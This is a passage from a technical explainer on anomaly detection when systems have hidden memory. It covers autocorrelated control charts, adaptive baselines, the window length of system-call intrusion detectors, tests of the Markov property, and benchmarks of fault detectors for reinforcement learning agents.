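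Tests on averages also miss more faults when readings are correlated. Suppose a fault shifts the average of a long window by three standard errors, calculated as though readings were independent. If they are independent, a 5% test misses the fault 15% of the time. Under AR(1) noise, the operator has to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 5%, and the miss rate rises to 59% at $\varphi = 0.5$ and 89% at $\varphi = 0.9$. Most of this loss is unavoidable, since correlated readings contain less information about their mean. The original threshold would catch more faults, but it would also raise far more false alarms.

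*The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) reports a similar slowdown for a chart of the ratio between two measurements. In one setting, the chart takes 19.1 samples on average to signal a small shift when there is no autocorrelation, and 59.7 when the autocorrelation coefficient is 0.7.

Operators also widen their limits when they have little normal data to set them with. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, warn that this makes real changes harder to detect. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, report that with only 50 normal readings, the limits must lie 3.61 estimated standard deviations from the mean instead of the usual three. A fault that shifts the mean by two standard deviations would then put about 5%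 of readings outside the limits, compared with 16% with the usual limits.

#### Residuals shrink a lasting shift

Charting residuals instead of readings lets the operator keep standard limits. But suppose the mean of an AR(1) process jumps by $\tau$ and stays there. The first reading after the jump is $\tau$ higher than the model predicts, on average. By the next step, the previous reading is also $\tau$ higher, and the model raises its prediction by $\varphi\tau$. From then on the average residual is only

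$$\tau - \varphi\tau = (1-\varphi)\,\tau.$$

The model has learned that high readings tend to follow high readings, so it predicts most of the fault. Larsen and colleagues derive the same pattern as a special case of a more general time-series model.

The next table shows how a residual chart responds to a jump equal to one standard deviation of the original readings. The chart's limits are set at three standard deviations of the residuals, and ordinary variation alone crosses them on 0.27% of steps.

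| $\varphi$ | Shift in first residual, in residual standard deviations | Shift in later residuals | Chance of alarm at first step | Chance at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.23 | 24% | 0.34% |

At $\varphi = 0.9$, the chart has one good chance to detect the jump. If it misses, the alarm rate stays barely above the false alarm rate for as long as the fault lasts, and the next alarm takes about 290 more steps on average.

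A CUSUM can add up the small shift that remains, but it too was slower under positive autocorrelation in simulations by Larsen and colleagues. They compared it with a test designed for residuals with one large error followed by many small ones, and set both to give a false alarm every 370 steps on average. Under positive autocorrelation, CUSUM was generally faster for jumps smaller than one standard deviation of the readings, and the pattern test was faster for larger ones. In the most extreme case, CUSUM took more than 30 times as long.

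#### A baseline that learns the failure

Many detectors keep updating their baseline for normal readings so that harmless changes don't trigger alarms forever. A simple version moves the baseline a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards each new reading. After a lasting jump, the gap between the readings and the baseline shrinks by that fraction at every step. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the gap halves about every 14 steps, and less than 5% remains after 60.

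A slow drift is worse. If the readings rise by $g$ per step, the gap between the average reading and the baseline settles at $g/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and a rise of 0.05 standard deviations per step, that gap never exceeds one standard deviation. After 1,000 steps the system has moved 50 standard deviations from where it started, but the average reading is still well within a detector's alarm limits of three standard deviations.

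Capizzi and Masarotto proposed a more cautious scheme, which holds new readings back and adds them to the baseline only when they look normal. A group of $d$ waiting readings passes if its average squared deviation, with deviations measured in baseline standard deviations, is below $1.5 - 50/d$. Normal readings average about 1. A shift of half a standard deviation raises this only to about 1.25, so the faulty readings should pass after roughly 200 steps.

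Huberts and colleagues simulated 6,000 charts that used this rule, each with a baseline of 50 normal readings. For a shift of half a standard deviation, more than 60% of the charts added faulty readings to their baseline before raising any alarm.

They also found that updating the baseline can be worth the risk when it is small, because extra readings make the limits more accurate, even if some are slightly faulty, and allow the chart to use narrower limits. In a case study of bolts in truck engines, a chart with looser update settings detected a shift more than two batches earlier than one whose stricter settings never triggered an update. But when the initial baseline contained 500 readings or more, updating often made detection worse. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, make updates less likely when a fault seems likely.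 In their simulations, this improved the detection of small and early shifts, which charts that update at every step usually detect poorly.

### A failure that only its duration reveals

Suppose a backup on the example server hangs and never finishes. The load is high on 80% of steps, as in any backup. A detector with a belief state soon predicts high load, so it gives these high readings much lower surprise scores than it gives the first high reading of a healthy backup after a quiet spell. A hung backup's readings have the same distribution as those of a healthy backup that has been running for the same length of time, so no threshold on individual scores can separate the two, even though the scores use the full history.

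The duration can. A healthy backup continues at each step with probability 0.9, so the chance that it outlasts 60 further steps is

$$0.9^{60} \approx 0.0018,$$

or about 0.2%. If the monitor can read the mode from a log, it can raise an alarm whenever a backup runs for more than 60 steps. This catches every hung backup and flags one healthy backup in 556, which amounts to one false alarm in about 61,000 steps. The rule of 15 high readings in a row needs 137 steps on average to catch the hung backup, and it produces a separate false alarm about every 4,850 steps.

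If the mode is hidden, the monitor can compare how probable the load readings are under the two explanations, hung and healthy. After $n$ steps of a backup, the readings can be at most $(1/0.9)^n$ times as probable under "hung" as under "healthy". This limit is 1.11 after one step, which is almost no evidence, and 556 after 60, so the monitor has to combine the readings from many steps.

A hidden Markov model with a single backup state also limits how quickly the monitor can detect a hung backup. In this model, a backup that has run for 500 steps is as likely to end at the next step as one that has run for five. If real backups always took between 8 and 12 steps, a hang would be obvious at step 13, but the model couldn't represent that time limit unless an engineer added the backup's age to the state.

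### When the window is too short

A detector with a fixed window can't measure a duration longer than the window. In the even process, a standard example from the theory of hidden Markov models, no window is long enough. The process outputs zeros and ones, with ones occurring only in blocks of even length between zeros. After a zero or a completed pair of ones, it outputs a zero or starts a new pair with equal probability. Two hidden states are enough to generate it, because they only need to record whether the current block has an odd or even number of ones so far.

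Suppose a fault adds an extra 1, so that a block has seven. The fault shows only in the complete nine-symbol pattern 011111110. Every shorter piece of it also occurs in normal operation, so a detector that checks eight-symbol windows against a list of permitted windows finds nothing wrong. A longer window would catch this fault but miss the same fault in a long enough block. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* lists the shortest forbidden patterns as 010, 01110, 0111110 and so on without end, and *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) states that no Markov chain of finite order can represent the process.

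For randomly placed faults, the practical loss may be small. If the extra one lands in a randomly chosen block of ones, a window of eight misses the fault 25% of the time and a window of 20 misses it 0.4% of the time. An attacker who can choose the block can still pick one too long for the window. A window can also forecast accurately and still miss these faults. According to a fit in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, statistics on blocks of ten symbols leave only about 0.01 bits more uncertainty about the next symbol than the entire past would. An engineer who chose the window by its average forecasts would probably stop at ten symbols, but a window of ten can't reveal an odd block of nine ones.

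A detector that stores one bit, odd or even, catches every such fault as soon as the block ends. It can also learn from short histories what to store. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* describes a method that recovered the two states from 10,000 symbols using histories of length three.

#### Why six system calls?

The window problem came up in computer security in the 1990s. Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico developed a detector, later called stide, for spotting break-ins from a program's system calls, the requests the program makes to the operating system. Stide slides a window over the calls from normal runs and stores every sequence it finds. It then flags any sequence not in the store. The group found that it needed windows of at least six calls to detect something in every recorded attack, but nobody knew why. Another team had found that windows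 of two calls worked just as well on its own data.

Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced the number to the minimal foreign sequence, which never occurs in the training data although every shorter piece of it does. The forbidden patterns of the even process have the same structure. If the window is shorter than the minimal foreign sequence, every piece of the sequence that stide checks has a match in the training data.

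They tested this with a synthetic training stream of a million symbols. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into test streams and tried every window length from 2 to 15. Stide detected a sequence exactly when the window was at least as long as the sequence. They then searched the New Mexico data. Ten of the 11 attack traces they listed contained a minimal foreign sequence of length two, so a window of two calls would have been enough to detect them. The remaining trace, "decode 1", contained just one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long (fork, connect, close, close, connect, open) and so required a window of at least six.

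Stide missed anomalies partly because of its window and partly because it ignores how often a sequence occurs. Tan and Maxion ran a second detector on the same synthetic data, one that uses the probability of each symbol given the preceding ones. It detected all the inserted sequences, even with a window of two, because they were built from pieces that were rare in training. A sequence built from common pieces would be harder for it to detect.

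They also caution that nobody had shown the six calls in "decode 1" to be part of the attack. The sequence may have been normal behaviour that the training data happened not to include, in which case the famous window length came from a false alarm.

Lengthening the window to be safe can cause false alarms. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length, so a real system will sooner or later produce a normal one that the store lacks. Tan and Maxion say that an overlong window wastes computing power without reducing accuracy, but that holds only if the training data contain every normal sequence of that length. An engineer also can't find the right length from normal data alone, because foreign sequences appear only in the data under test. An attacker may be able to exploit the choice of length too. Tan and Maxion report preliminary results in which they could alter an attack so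 that it left only normal sequences, or only foreign ones too long for the window.

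## How can one tell hidden memory from a real change?

Tests for hidden memory check whether earlier readings improve a forecast that already uses the current observation and action. If they do, the system may have hidden state, but a change in its behaviour partway through the record can produce the same result. Telling the two apart often takes information that the readings don't contain.

### Does history improve the forecast?

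An engineer can run the check on the example server by counting high readings. A record of 1,000 steps has about 91 of them, of which about 53 follow another high reading and 38 follow a low one. The next reading is also high 71.5% of the time in the first group and 39.8% of the time in the second. This difference is about three standard errors, so 1,000 steps are usually enough to show that the load has memory.

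The forecast has to take the operator's actions as an input. Suppose an operator pauses some jobs whenever the load has been high for three steps. Past readings then help predict a drop in load, even on a server with no hidden state, because they predict the pause. Once the forecast includes the pause, earlier readings no longer improve it.

Continuous readings rarely repeat exactly, so analysts usually fit a model and check its residuals for autocorrelation. With $n$ residuals, a sample autocorrelation beyond about $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$ is evidence at the 5% level that some dependence remains. In the earlier example, where an AR(1) process has $\varphi = 0.9$ but the model uses 0.7, neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.32. The limit for 1,000 readings is 0.06, so the check easily detects the error.

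Correlated residuals don't prove that a system has hidden state, because a wrong model of a Markov process can also produce them. Uncorrelated residuals don't rule out hidden state either, because a hidden mode may change only how noisy the readings are. The residuals are then uncorrelated, but a large one makes another large one more likely. An analyst can find this dependence by checking the squared residuals for correlation.

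Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test that doesn't require the analyst to choose a particular form of model. A forward learner predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and a backward learner reconstructs the previous observation and action from the same information. If the present separates the past from the future, the errors of the two learners are unrelated. In simplified form, with observations $O$ and actions $A$, the test averages their product over the record:

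$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big[f(O_{t+1}) - \hat f(O_t, A_t)\big]\,\big[g(O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}) - \hat g(O_t, A_t)\big].$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are sine and cosine waves with random frequencies, which allow the test to detect nonlinear dependence. Shi and colleagues used random forests as learners, tried 100 random pairs of waves and several gaps between past and future, and took the largest average. They set the threshold for that maximum by simulation. Under the Markov hypothesis, the expected product is zero if either learner is correct, so the test is less sensitive to errors in one of them than a test that uses only a forward learner.

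Analysts can also use the test to estimate how much history a model needs. They treat the last $k$ observations and actions as the state, start with $k=1$, and lengthen the window until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. Shi and colleagues did this with eight weeks of hourly data, including blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin, from six people with type 1 diabetes. The p-values for windows of one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours at the 1% significance level.

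How much history appears necessary depends on the test. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the 2020 test sometimes rejects too often, and compares it with a newer one by Zhou and colleagues. At the 5% level, both tests reject three hours of history as sufficient and accept four. But the newer test's p-value for three hours is 0.03, so at the original 1% level it would have accepted a shorter history. Longer histories also didn't consistently improve the learned insulin policy. Its estimated return (closer to zero is better) rose from −90.8 with one hour of data to −57.5 with two, fell to −63.8 with three, and peaked at −52.6 with four.

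For some systems, no window is long enough. In the Tiger problem, a standard test case, a tiger sits behind one of two doors and an agent can listen for it. Each listen indicates the right door 70% of the time. The tiger never moves, so every earlier listen still contains information about the next. Shi and colleagues simulated 20 listens per game and tested windows of up to ten. At the 10% significance level, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations in almost all settings. It rejected less often for longer windows, which already contain most of the information about where the tiger is. A majority vote over seven listens gives the right door 87% of the time. A failure to reject the Markov property may therefore mean only that the remaining memory is too weak to detect in the available data.

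### Comparing two estimates of value

An agent that learns from rewards can detect hidden state without predicting observations. The value of an observation is the total reward the agent can expect after it, usually with later rewards discounted. The agent can estimate this value by averaging the total rewards that followed the observation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant. A setting $\lambda$ moves between the two methods, from one-step TD at 0 to full averaging at 1.

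Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, define the lambda discrepancy as the size of the difference between two such estimates:

$$\Lambda = \big\lVert Q^{\lambda_1} - Q^{\lambda_2} \big\rVert,$$

where $Q^{\lambda}$ lists the estimated value of every action after every observation. They prove that it is zero when the observations are Markov.

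One example is a T-shaped maze. The colour of the starting square, blue or red, shows which way to turn at the far end, but the corridor and junction look the same either way. Suppose blue means up, the goal is worth 1, a wrong turn is worth 0, and a memoryless agent turns up two-thirds of the time. Averaging actual rewards gives a blue start a value of 2/3 and a red start a value of 1/3. One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning instead estimates each start's value from the next corridor square, which is worth 1/2 on average, so both starts get 1/2. The difference of 1/6 at each start shows that the corridor hides which way the goal is.

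If the agent went up exactly half the time, both methods would give 1/2 and the discrepancy would be zero. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a nonzero discrepancy, almost every policy does. But they also built an environment where the discrepancy is zero for every policy. The agent sees two colours and must choose a direction according to whether they match, and the rewards cancel so that every observation has an expected return of zero. Adding one bit of memory, updated by a random rule, almost always exposed the hidden state.

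The discrepancy depends on rewards, so it can miss hidden state that doesn't affect them. This limitation is acceptable when the goal is to increase an agent's reward, but a monitor may need to detect a hidden fault long before it lowers that reward.

### A score for how much history matters

A significance test can show that history matters without showing how much. Mysore proposed the Markov Violation Score (MVS) to measure how much it matters, using only recorded observations and actions.

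The first stage trains a random forest to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. Its purpose is to remove nonlinear but Markov behaviour, such as the swing of a pendulum, which a linear method could mistake for memory. The second stage takes the forest's residuals and fits two ridge regressions, which are linear models that penalise large coefficients. One uses the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous observation–action pairs. Both learn from the first 70% of the record and predict the remaining 30%. The score is the share of squared error that history removes:

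$$\mathrm{MVS} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{current}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{history}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{current}}}\right).$$

Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks, training agents on each with up to three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and SAC), for 16 environment–algorithm pairs. After training, Mysore added AR(1) sensor noise to the recorded observations at six levels of persistence, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.9, and repeated everything with ten random seeds, for 960 runs in all. The table shows the Spearman correlation between $\alpha$ and the score. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with $\alpha$ and −1 if it always falls.

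| Environment | Observed variables | PPO | A2C | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.64 | 0.52 | −0.72 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −0.50 | −0.47 | – |
| CartPole | 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Pendulum | 3 | −0.76 | −0.28 | −0.76 |

The score rose with the injected noise in seven pairs, fell in eight, and showed no significant trend in one.

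Mysore attributes the results that trended the wrong way to the first stage. A well-trained agent may follow nearly the same path every time, so any departure is probably sensor error. Part of that error carries over to the next reading, and a flexible forest can learn to predict that part from the current reading alone. The residuals then contain little that the history model can detect. Mysore expects this mainly in environments with few observed variables, although CartPole, with only four, showed the right trend.

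The forest is probably not the whole explanation. Mysore also computed a linear score, which compares forecasts with and without history and doesn't use a forest, and it fell in the same eight pairs. History may really have become less useful there. Suppose the true signal is an AR(1) process with $\varphi = 0.9$, and the signal and added noise each have variance 1. If the noise is independent from step to step, two extra readings reduce the squared error of the best linear forecast by 8.6%, because they help average out the noise. If the noise also has $\alpha = 0.9$, the sum is itself an AR(1) process and earlier readings add nothing. An accurate score would then fall from 0.086 to 0 as the noise became more persistent, so $\alpha$ isn't a reliable measure of how much history matters.

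Mysore also trained agents with the noise present. Reward was significantly lower at $\alpha = 0.9$ than at $\alpha = 0$ in 13 of the 16 pairs, and the PPO agent's reward on CartPole fell from 500 to 53. But in this design, noise with $\alpha = 0.9$ has 5.3 times the variance of noise with $\alpha = 0$, and Mysore acknowledges that some of the loss may come from the larger variance.

In a more practical experiment, Mysore used the score to choose an agent's design. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and normally observes two positions and two velocities. When Mysore hid the velocities, the score for a trained agent rose from 0.00 to 0.42, and the agent's average reward was only 43 out of 500. An agent that also received the two previous observations earned the full 500, since successive positions reveal velocity. With all four variables visible, both designs earned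 500, so the score would have led to the right choice in both conditions.

The score depended heavily on which policy was acting. On recordings from a random policy with the velocities hidden, it was only 0.002, although the observations lacked the same information. An engineer who tested a monitor's inputs on random activity could conclude that the monitor needed no memory, and then deploy it on a trained agent, where history matters a lot.

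The experiment also shows that a fault can create hidden state. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change the observations and can make a fully observed system partially observed, from semantic anomalies, which change how the system itself behaves. If a velocity sensor fails, past observations may start to improve forecasts even though the machine still follows the same physical laws.

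### A new regime, or an old one not yet seen?

The forward-backward test assumes that the system's rule stays fixed throughout the record, so a change in that rule can also make the test reject. Suppose a server has no hidden modes and its loads are independent, but its share of high readings jumps from 5% to 40% halfway through the record. In the pooled data, the reading after a high one is also high 39% of the time if the high one was preceded by another high reading, and 34% of the time if it was preceded by a low one. The earlier reading seems to help predict the next one because it is a clue to which half of the record the readings came from.

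Tests for change can mistake a switch in hidden context for a lasting change. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) estimate how valuable each action is in each state before and after every possible change point, then test whether the largest difference is too big to be chance. Their method assumes that the state is Markov at every step. If a hidden context switches once during the record, the values differ before and after the switch, so the method can report a change even though the context may later switch back.

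In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, changes occur every 50 steps on average. Each one reverses the effect of the agent's actions, so every second change restores the earlier regime. Their method learns only from data after the latest change. It did about as well as a version that was given the true change points, but that version also discarded the older data and had to relearn regimes that had occurred before.

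In the 1990s, research on concept drift, where the relationship a model has learned stops holding, began to study regimes that return. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes learning programs that keep a window of recent examples, store descriptions of earlier concepts, and reuse a stored description when its context returns. This avoids relearning, but a program can only recognise a context that has occurred before, so an ordinary context looks as new as a permanent change the first time it appears.

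A finite record may not show whether a shift comes from hidden memory or a real change. Suppose a server alternates between its usual work, which lasts 400 days on average, and data migrations, which raise its load and last 40 days on average. The chance of a switch at any time doesn't depend on how long the current phase has lasted. About 71% of 100-day records contain no migration, so a detector trained on such a record will probably treat the next migration as an anomaly.

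Now suppose the record has 80 ordinary days followed by 20 days of high load. One explanation is a migration, which ends on any given day with probability 1/40. The other is a permanent change that was equally likely to begin when it did and produces the same loads. As with the hung backup, the only evidence is the duration. The migration could have ended on any of the 19 days after the first and didn't, which had probability

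$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{40}\right)^{19} \approx 0.62.$$

The record is therefore only 1.6 times as probable under a permanent change as under a migration. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a permanent change is now 62%. For the ratio to reach 20, the record would need about 119 days without a return to normal, or about 1,200 if migrations lasted 400 days on average. An analyst can propose a hidden context slow enough to explain the record almost as well as a permanent change does, however long the record is.

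Even a confirmed return wouldn't prove that the regime is harmless, since a loose cable can also fail and recover repeatedly. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the question of which context a system is in from the question of whether that context is acceptable. They use the block contextual Markov decision process, in which a context $c$ determines both the possible states and the transition probabilities, and can change within an episode. They divide the contexts into a normal set and an anomalous set that don't overlap, and look for a function $p$ such that

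$$p(c) > p(c') \quad \text{for every normal } c \text{ and every anomalous } c'.$$

Under this definition, an unusual observation in a normal context isn't an anomaly, while an ordinary-looking one in an anomalous context is. Although $p$ is called a density, the actual frequency of contexts won't always work as $p$, because a stocktaking day that comes once a year is normal but rarer than a fault that occurs every month.

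Müller and colleagues acknowledge that training data usually cover only some of the normal contexts and that a detector has to infer the context from the readings, which they assume is possible. In practice they reduce the task to deciding whether a context is familiar, so a first migration is classed with real faults. Their definition makes clear what a detector should do with an unseen normal context, but the detector still lacks the data needed to recognise one.

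### What breaks the tie

Longer records help if the context returns within them. In the migration example, only about 7% of 1,000-day records contain no migration, compared with 71% of 100-day ones. Records from several machines can shorten the wait. If ten servers migrate independently, the chance that none migrates within the same 100 days is about 3%. But if the whole company migrates at once, records from ten servers are no more informative about the timing than records from one.

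A log of the context can show sooner whether there has been a real change. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) tests whether the distribution of a response, given the logged context and the treatment, stays the same over time. For the server, an engineer would compare this month's migration with earlier migrations instead of with ordinary days. If the load during migrations has stayed the same, the migration explains the shift. If it has risen, something else has changed. The same approach works for hidden memory. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's true location to the observations, their test rejected the Markov property only about as often as its significance level allows. The log has to be accurate, though, and if a context has never occurred before, there are no earlier readings to compare with.

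When no log exists, an engineer can intervene. Pausing the migration queue should lower the load if a migration is the cause, but should not affect a runaway program outside the queue. Running a standard set of jobs on the server can show whether it still responds as it did before the shift. Intervening can also be much faster than watching. After 20 listens in the Tiger problem, the best guess about the tiger's location is still wrong 3% of the time, while opening a door reveals the location immediately. But the agent loses 100 points if it opens the wrong door, and pausing a real migration or restarting a live server can also be expensive.

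## What have experiments with reinforcement learning agents found?

In a simulator, the experimenter decides what changes and when, and so knows whether a shift is a real change. Researchers have therefore tested many detectors on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. They train an agent, fit a detector to recordings of its normal runs, and then introduce a fault partway through new runs. These researchers call the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

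### How the detectors work

Danesh and Fern's main detector, built in 2021, is the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which can predict several steps ahead. To predict the observation at time $t$, the network starts from the history up to time $t-\Delta$ and samples the next observation. It treats that sample as a real observation, samples the one after it, and so on until time $t$. Five networks with eight samples each give 40 predictions to compare with the actual observation.

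A long prediction horizon $\Delta$ helps detect slow faults. When a sensor's error grew gradually, one-step predictions did much worse than predictions 10 or 20 steps ahead, probably because the latest readings already contained most of the error. But a long horizon delays detection, and it did worse than a short one when a sensor suddenly dropped to zero.

Recurrent memory also improved detection. When Danesh and Fern replaced it with a fixed window of past observations, the AUROC for one-step predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant, a four-legged robot. With CUSUM alarms, the detectors flagged around 10% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use.

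Haider and colleagues introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) in 2023. It uses only the current state and action to predict the next state. Each network in the ensemble outputs a probability distribution, from which PEDM draws several possible next states. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write the score as

$$a_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\big\rVert^2,$$

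where $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is the $k$-th sample from network $m$. A transition scores high only if none of the samples came close to it. PEDM matched RIQN on Danesh and Fern's benchmarks and did much better on new ones with altered physics, according to Nasvytis and colleagues in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*.

In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, a detector that scores recent observations without predicting them. From the last ten observations, it calculates hundreds of statistics for each observed variable, such as the minimum, number of peaks and autocorrelation. An isolation forest, which is a set of trees that repeatedly split the training data at random values, then scores these statistics. Unusual points end up alone after fewer splits, so a shorter path through the trees gives a higher anomaly score. DEXTER uses one forest per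 variable and averages their scores.

The alarm version, DEXTER+C, adds up the scores with CUSUM. To set its threshold, Nasvytis and colleagues split held-out normal data in half. They use the first half to calculate the average normal score. In each episode of the second half, they keep a running sum of the deviations from that average and record the highest value it reaches. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these values, so about 1% of normal episodes should trigger a false alarm.

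This method doesn't assume that scores are independent. If normal scores cluster, the maxima are higher and so is the threshold. But it needs a lot of normal data. If the threshold is the largest of $n$ episode maxima, a new normal episode exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$, so a target false alarm rate of 1% per episode requires at least 99 normal episodes.

The printed algorithm is also inconsistent, because its sum resets at zero during detection but not during calibration. A sum that resets can never be lower than one that doesn't, so the threshold is too low. With independent scores and long episodes, the false positive rate would be about 2% of episodes instead of 1%.

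### When only the correlation changes

In their main experiment, Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with independent noise at three levels, which reduced reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. Then, at a random point in each test episode, they made the noise correlated over time without changing its size. With one-step correlation, or AR(1) noise, each error includes a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous error, and with two-step correlation it includes a fraction $\varphi$ of the error two steps earlier.

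The simplest task has no moving parts, and the detector receives only the noise. In the control tasks below (CartPole, Acrobot and Reacher), the experimenters added the noise to the agent's observations. In Acrobot the agent has to swing up a pendulum, and in Reacher it moves a jointed arm to a target. The ranges cover the three noise levels. If a detector never raised an alarm, its detection time counts as the full episode, about 200 steps.

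| Task | Correlation | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps to alarm, PEDM with CUSUM | Steps to alarm, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | one-step | 0.51 | 0.89 | 200 | 20 |
| Noise only | two-step | 0.50 | 0.83 | 200 | 28 |
| CartPole | one-step | 0.55–0.60 | 0.81–0.93 | 133–199 | 13–23 |
| CartPole | two-step | 0.51–0.62 | 0.85–0.90 | 79–183 | 15–20 |
| Acrobot | one-step | 0.50–0.57 | 0.74–0.99 | 80–177 | 8–32 |
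| Acrobot | two-step | 0.53–0.54 | 0.71–0.95 | 170–199 | 12–43 |
| Reacher | one-step | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 | 18–21 | 12–61 |
| Reacher | two-step | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 | 194–201 | 72–197 |

PEDM fails on the noise-only task because it is trained on independent noise, where the current reading doesn't help predict the next one. A well-trained model therefore makes the same forecast every time, and its error depends only on how far the next reading is from the average. The fault makes the noise correlated, but that doesn't change how often readings are far from the average, so the scores have the same distribution before and after the fault.

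With two-step correlation, no score based on a single transition could do better than guessing on this task. Neighbouring errors remain independent, so each pair of readings has the same distribution as in training (a total variation distance of 0).

A window of ten readings does reveal the correlation. With $\varphi = 0.95$, the value in the paper's illustrations, neighbouring readings are on the same side of the average 90% of the time, compared with 50% for independent noise. These readings closely resemble the output of the failed coin that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9.

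The Reacher results fit this explanation. PEDM's forecasts here depend on the current observation, so correlation between neighbouring errors can change the size of its prediction errors. It detected one-step correlation well but scored no better than guessing on two-step correlation. With light noise, it beat DEXTER on one-step correlation, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.67, and raised alarms after 21 steps, compared with DEXTER's 61. But PEDM scored close to 0.5 on one-step correlation in CartPole and Acrobot, so using the current observation isn't always enough to detect such correlation.

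Results were weaker when Nasvytis and colleagues added the noise to the state, which changes what happens next. DEXTER still had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 settings. But on Reacher with one-step correlation, both detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.56 and rarely raised an alarm before the end of the episode.

Two changepoint detectors from statistics reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.79 on the noise-only task but only about 0.51 to 0.53 on Reacher. Nasvytis and colleagues report that in the vast majority of Reacher cases, the detectors raised an alarm at one of the earliest steps of the episode, so most of these alarms must have come before the fault. Both methods model anomaly-free data as draws from a fixed Gaussian distribution, and a moving arm probably violates that assumption from the start.

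### Sudden faults favour one-step prediction

PEDM was far better than DEXTER at detecting severe faults that don't involve correlated noise, such as a strong push on the cart or a change in the strength of the agent's actions. Across five severe faults in CartPole, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00, while DEXTER's was between 0.55 and 0.71. With CUSUM, PEDM raised alarms within about three steps. DEXTER+C took at least 50 steps and usually missed one of the faults.

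For mild versions of the same faults, DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of ten settings across CartPole and Reacher. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the difference to DEXTER's need for a longer window. This explains why DEXTER is slow to detect a sudden fault, but not why its AUROC on CartPole was lower for every severe fault than for the mild version.

A high AUROC also didn't guarantee an alarm. PEDM's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 on four severe faults in Reacher, but its CUSUM version took almost the whole episode to respond to three of them. One possible reason is that the paper reports whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC. A detector can therefore have a high reported AUROC even if its scores fall after a fault, but CUSUM raises an alarm only when scores rise.

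A badly placed threshold can cause the same problem. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had the highest average AUROC of eight detectors, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data. Many anomalous scores were higher than normal scores at the same point in an episode but still below the threshold.

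### Two statistics instead of hundreds

DEXTER's statistics are expensive to compute, and later work suggests that most of them are unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the window of ten observations and the isolation forests but used only two statistics per variable. One is the average over the window. The other measures how close the latest reading $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

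$$k = s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\Big),$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings and $w$ is the window length. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

Aljaafari and colleagues repeated the correlated-noise tests on CartPole and Reacher. In their tables, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 settings and a lower one in seven. Its clearest advantage over DEXTER was on two-step correlation in Reacher's observations, where it scored 0.77 to 0.80 and DEXTER scored 0.60 to 0.63. DEEDEE also had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of the 24 settings.

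They leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither statistic measures autocorrelation. Both statistics respond to correlation indirectly, which is at least part of the answer. For noise of constant size and $\varphi = 0.95$, one-step correlation makes the variance of a ten-reading average 8.5 times as large as for independent noise, and the expected sum of squared differences in the formula falls to about 22% of its normal value. Two-step correlation still makes the variance of the average 4.6 times as large.

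But an average also changes when a system enters another normal mode. If the training runs don't include that mode, DEEDEE can flag it for the same reason it flags correlated noise.

### Does comparing forward and backward predictions help?

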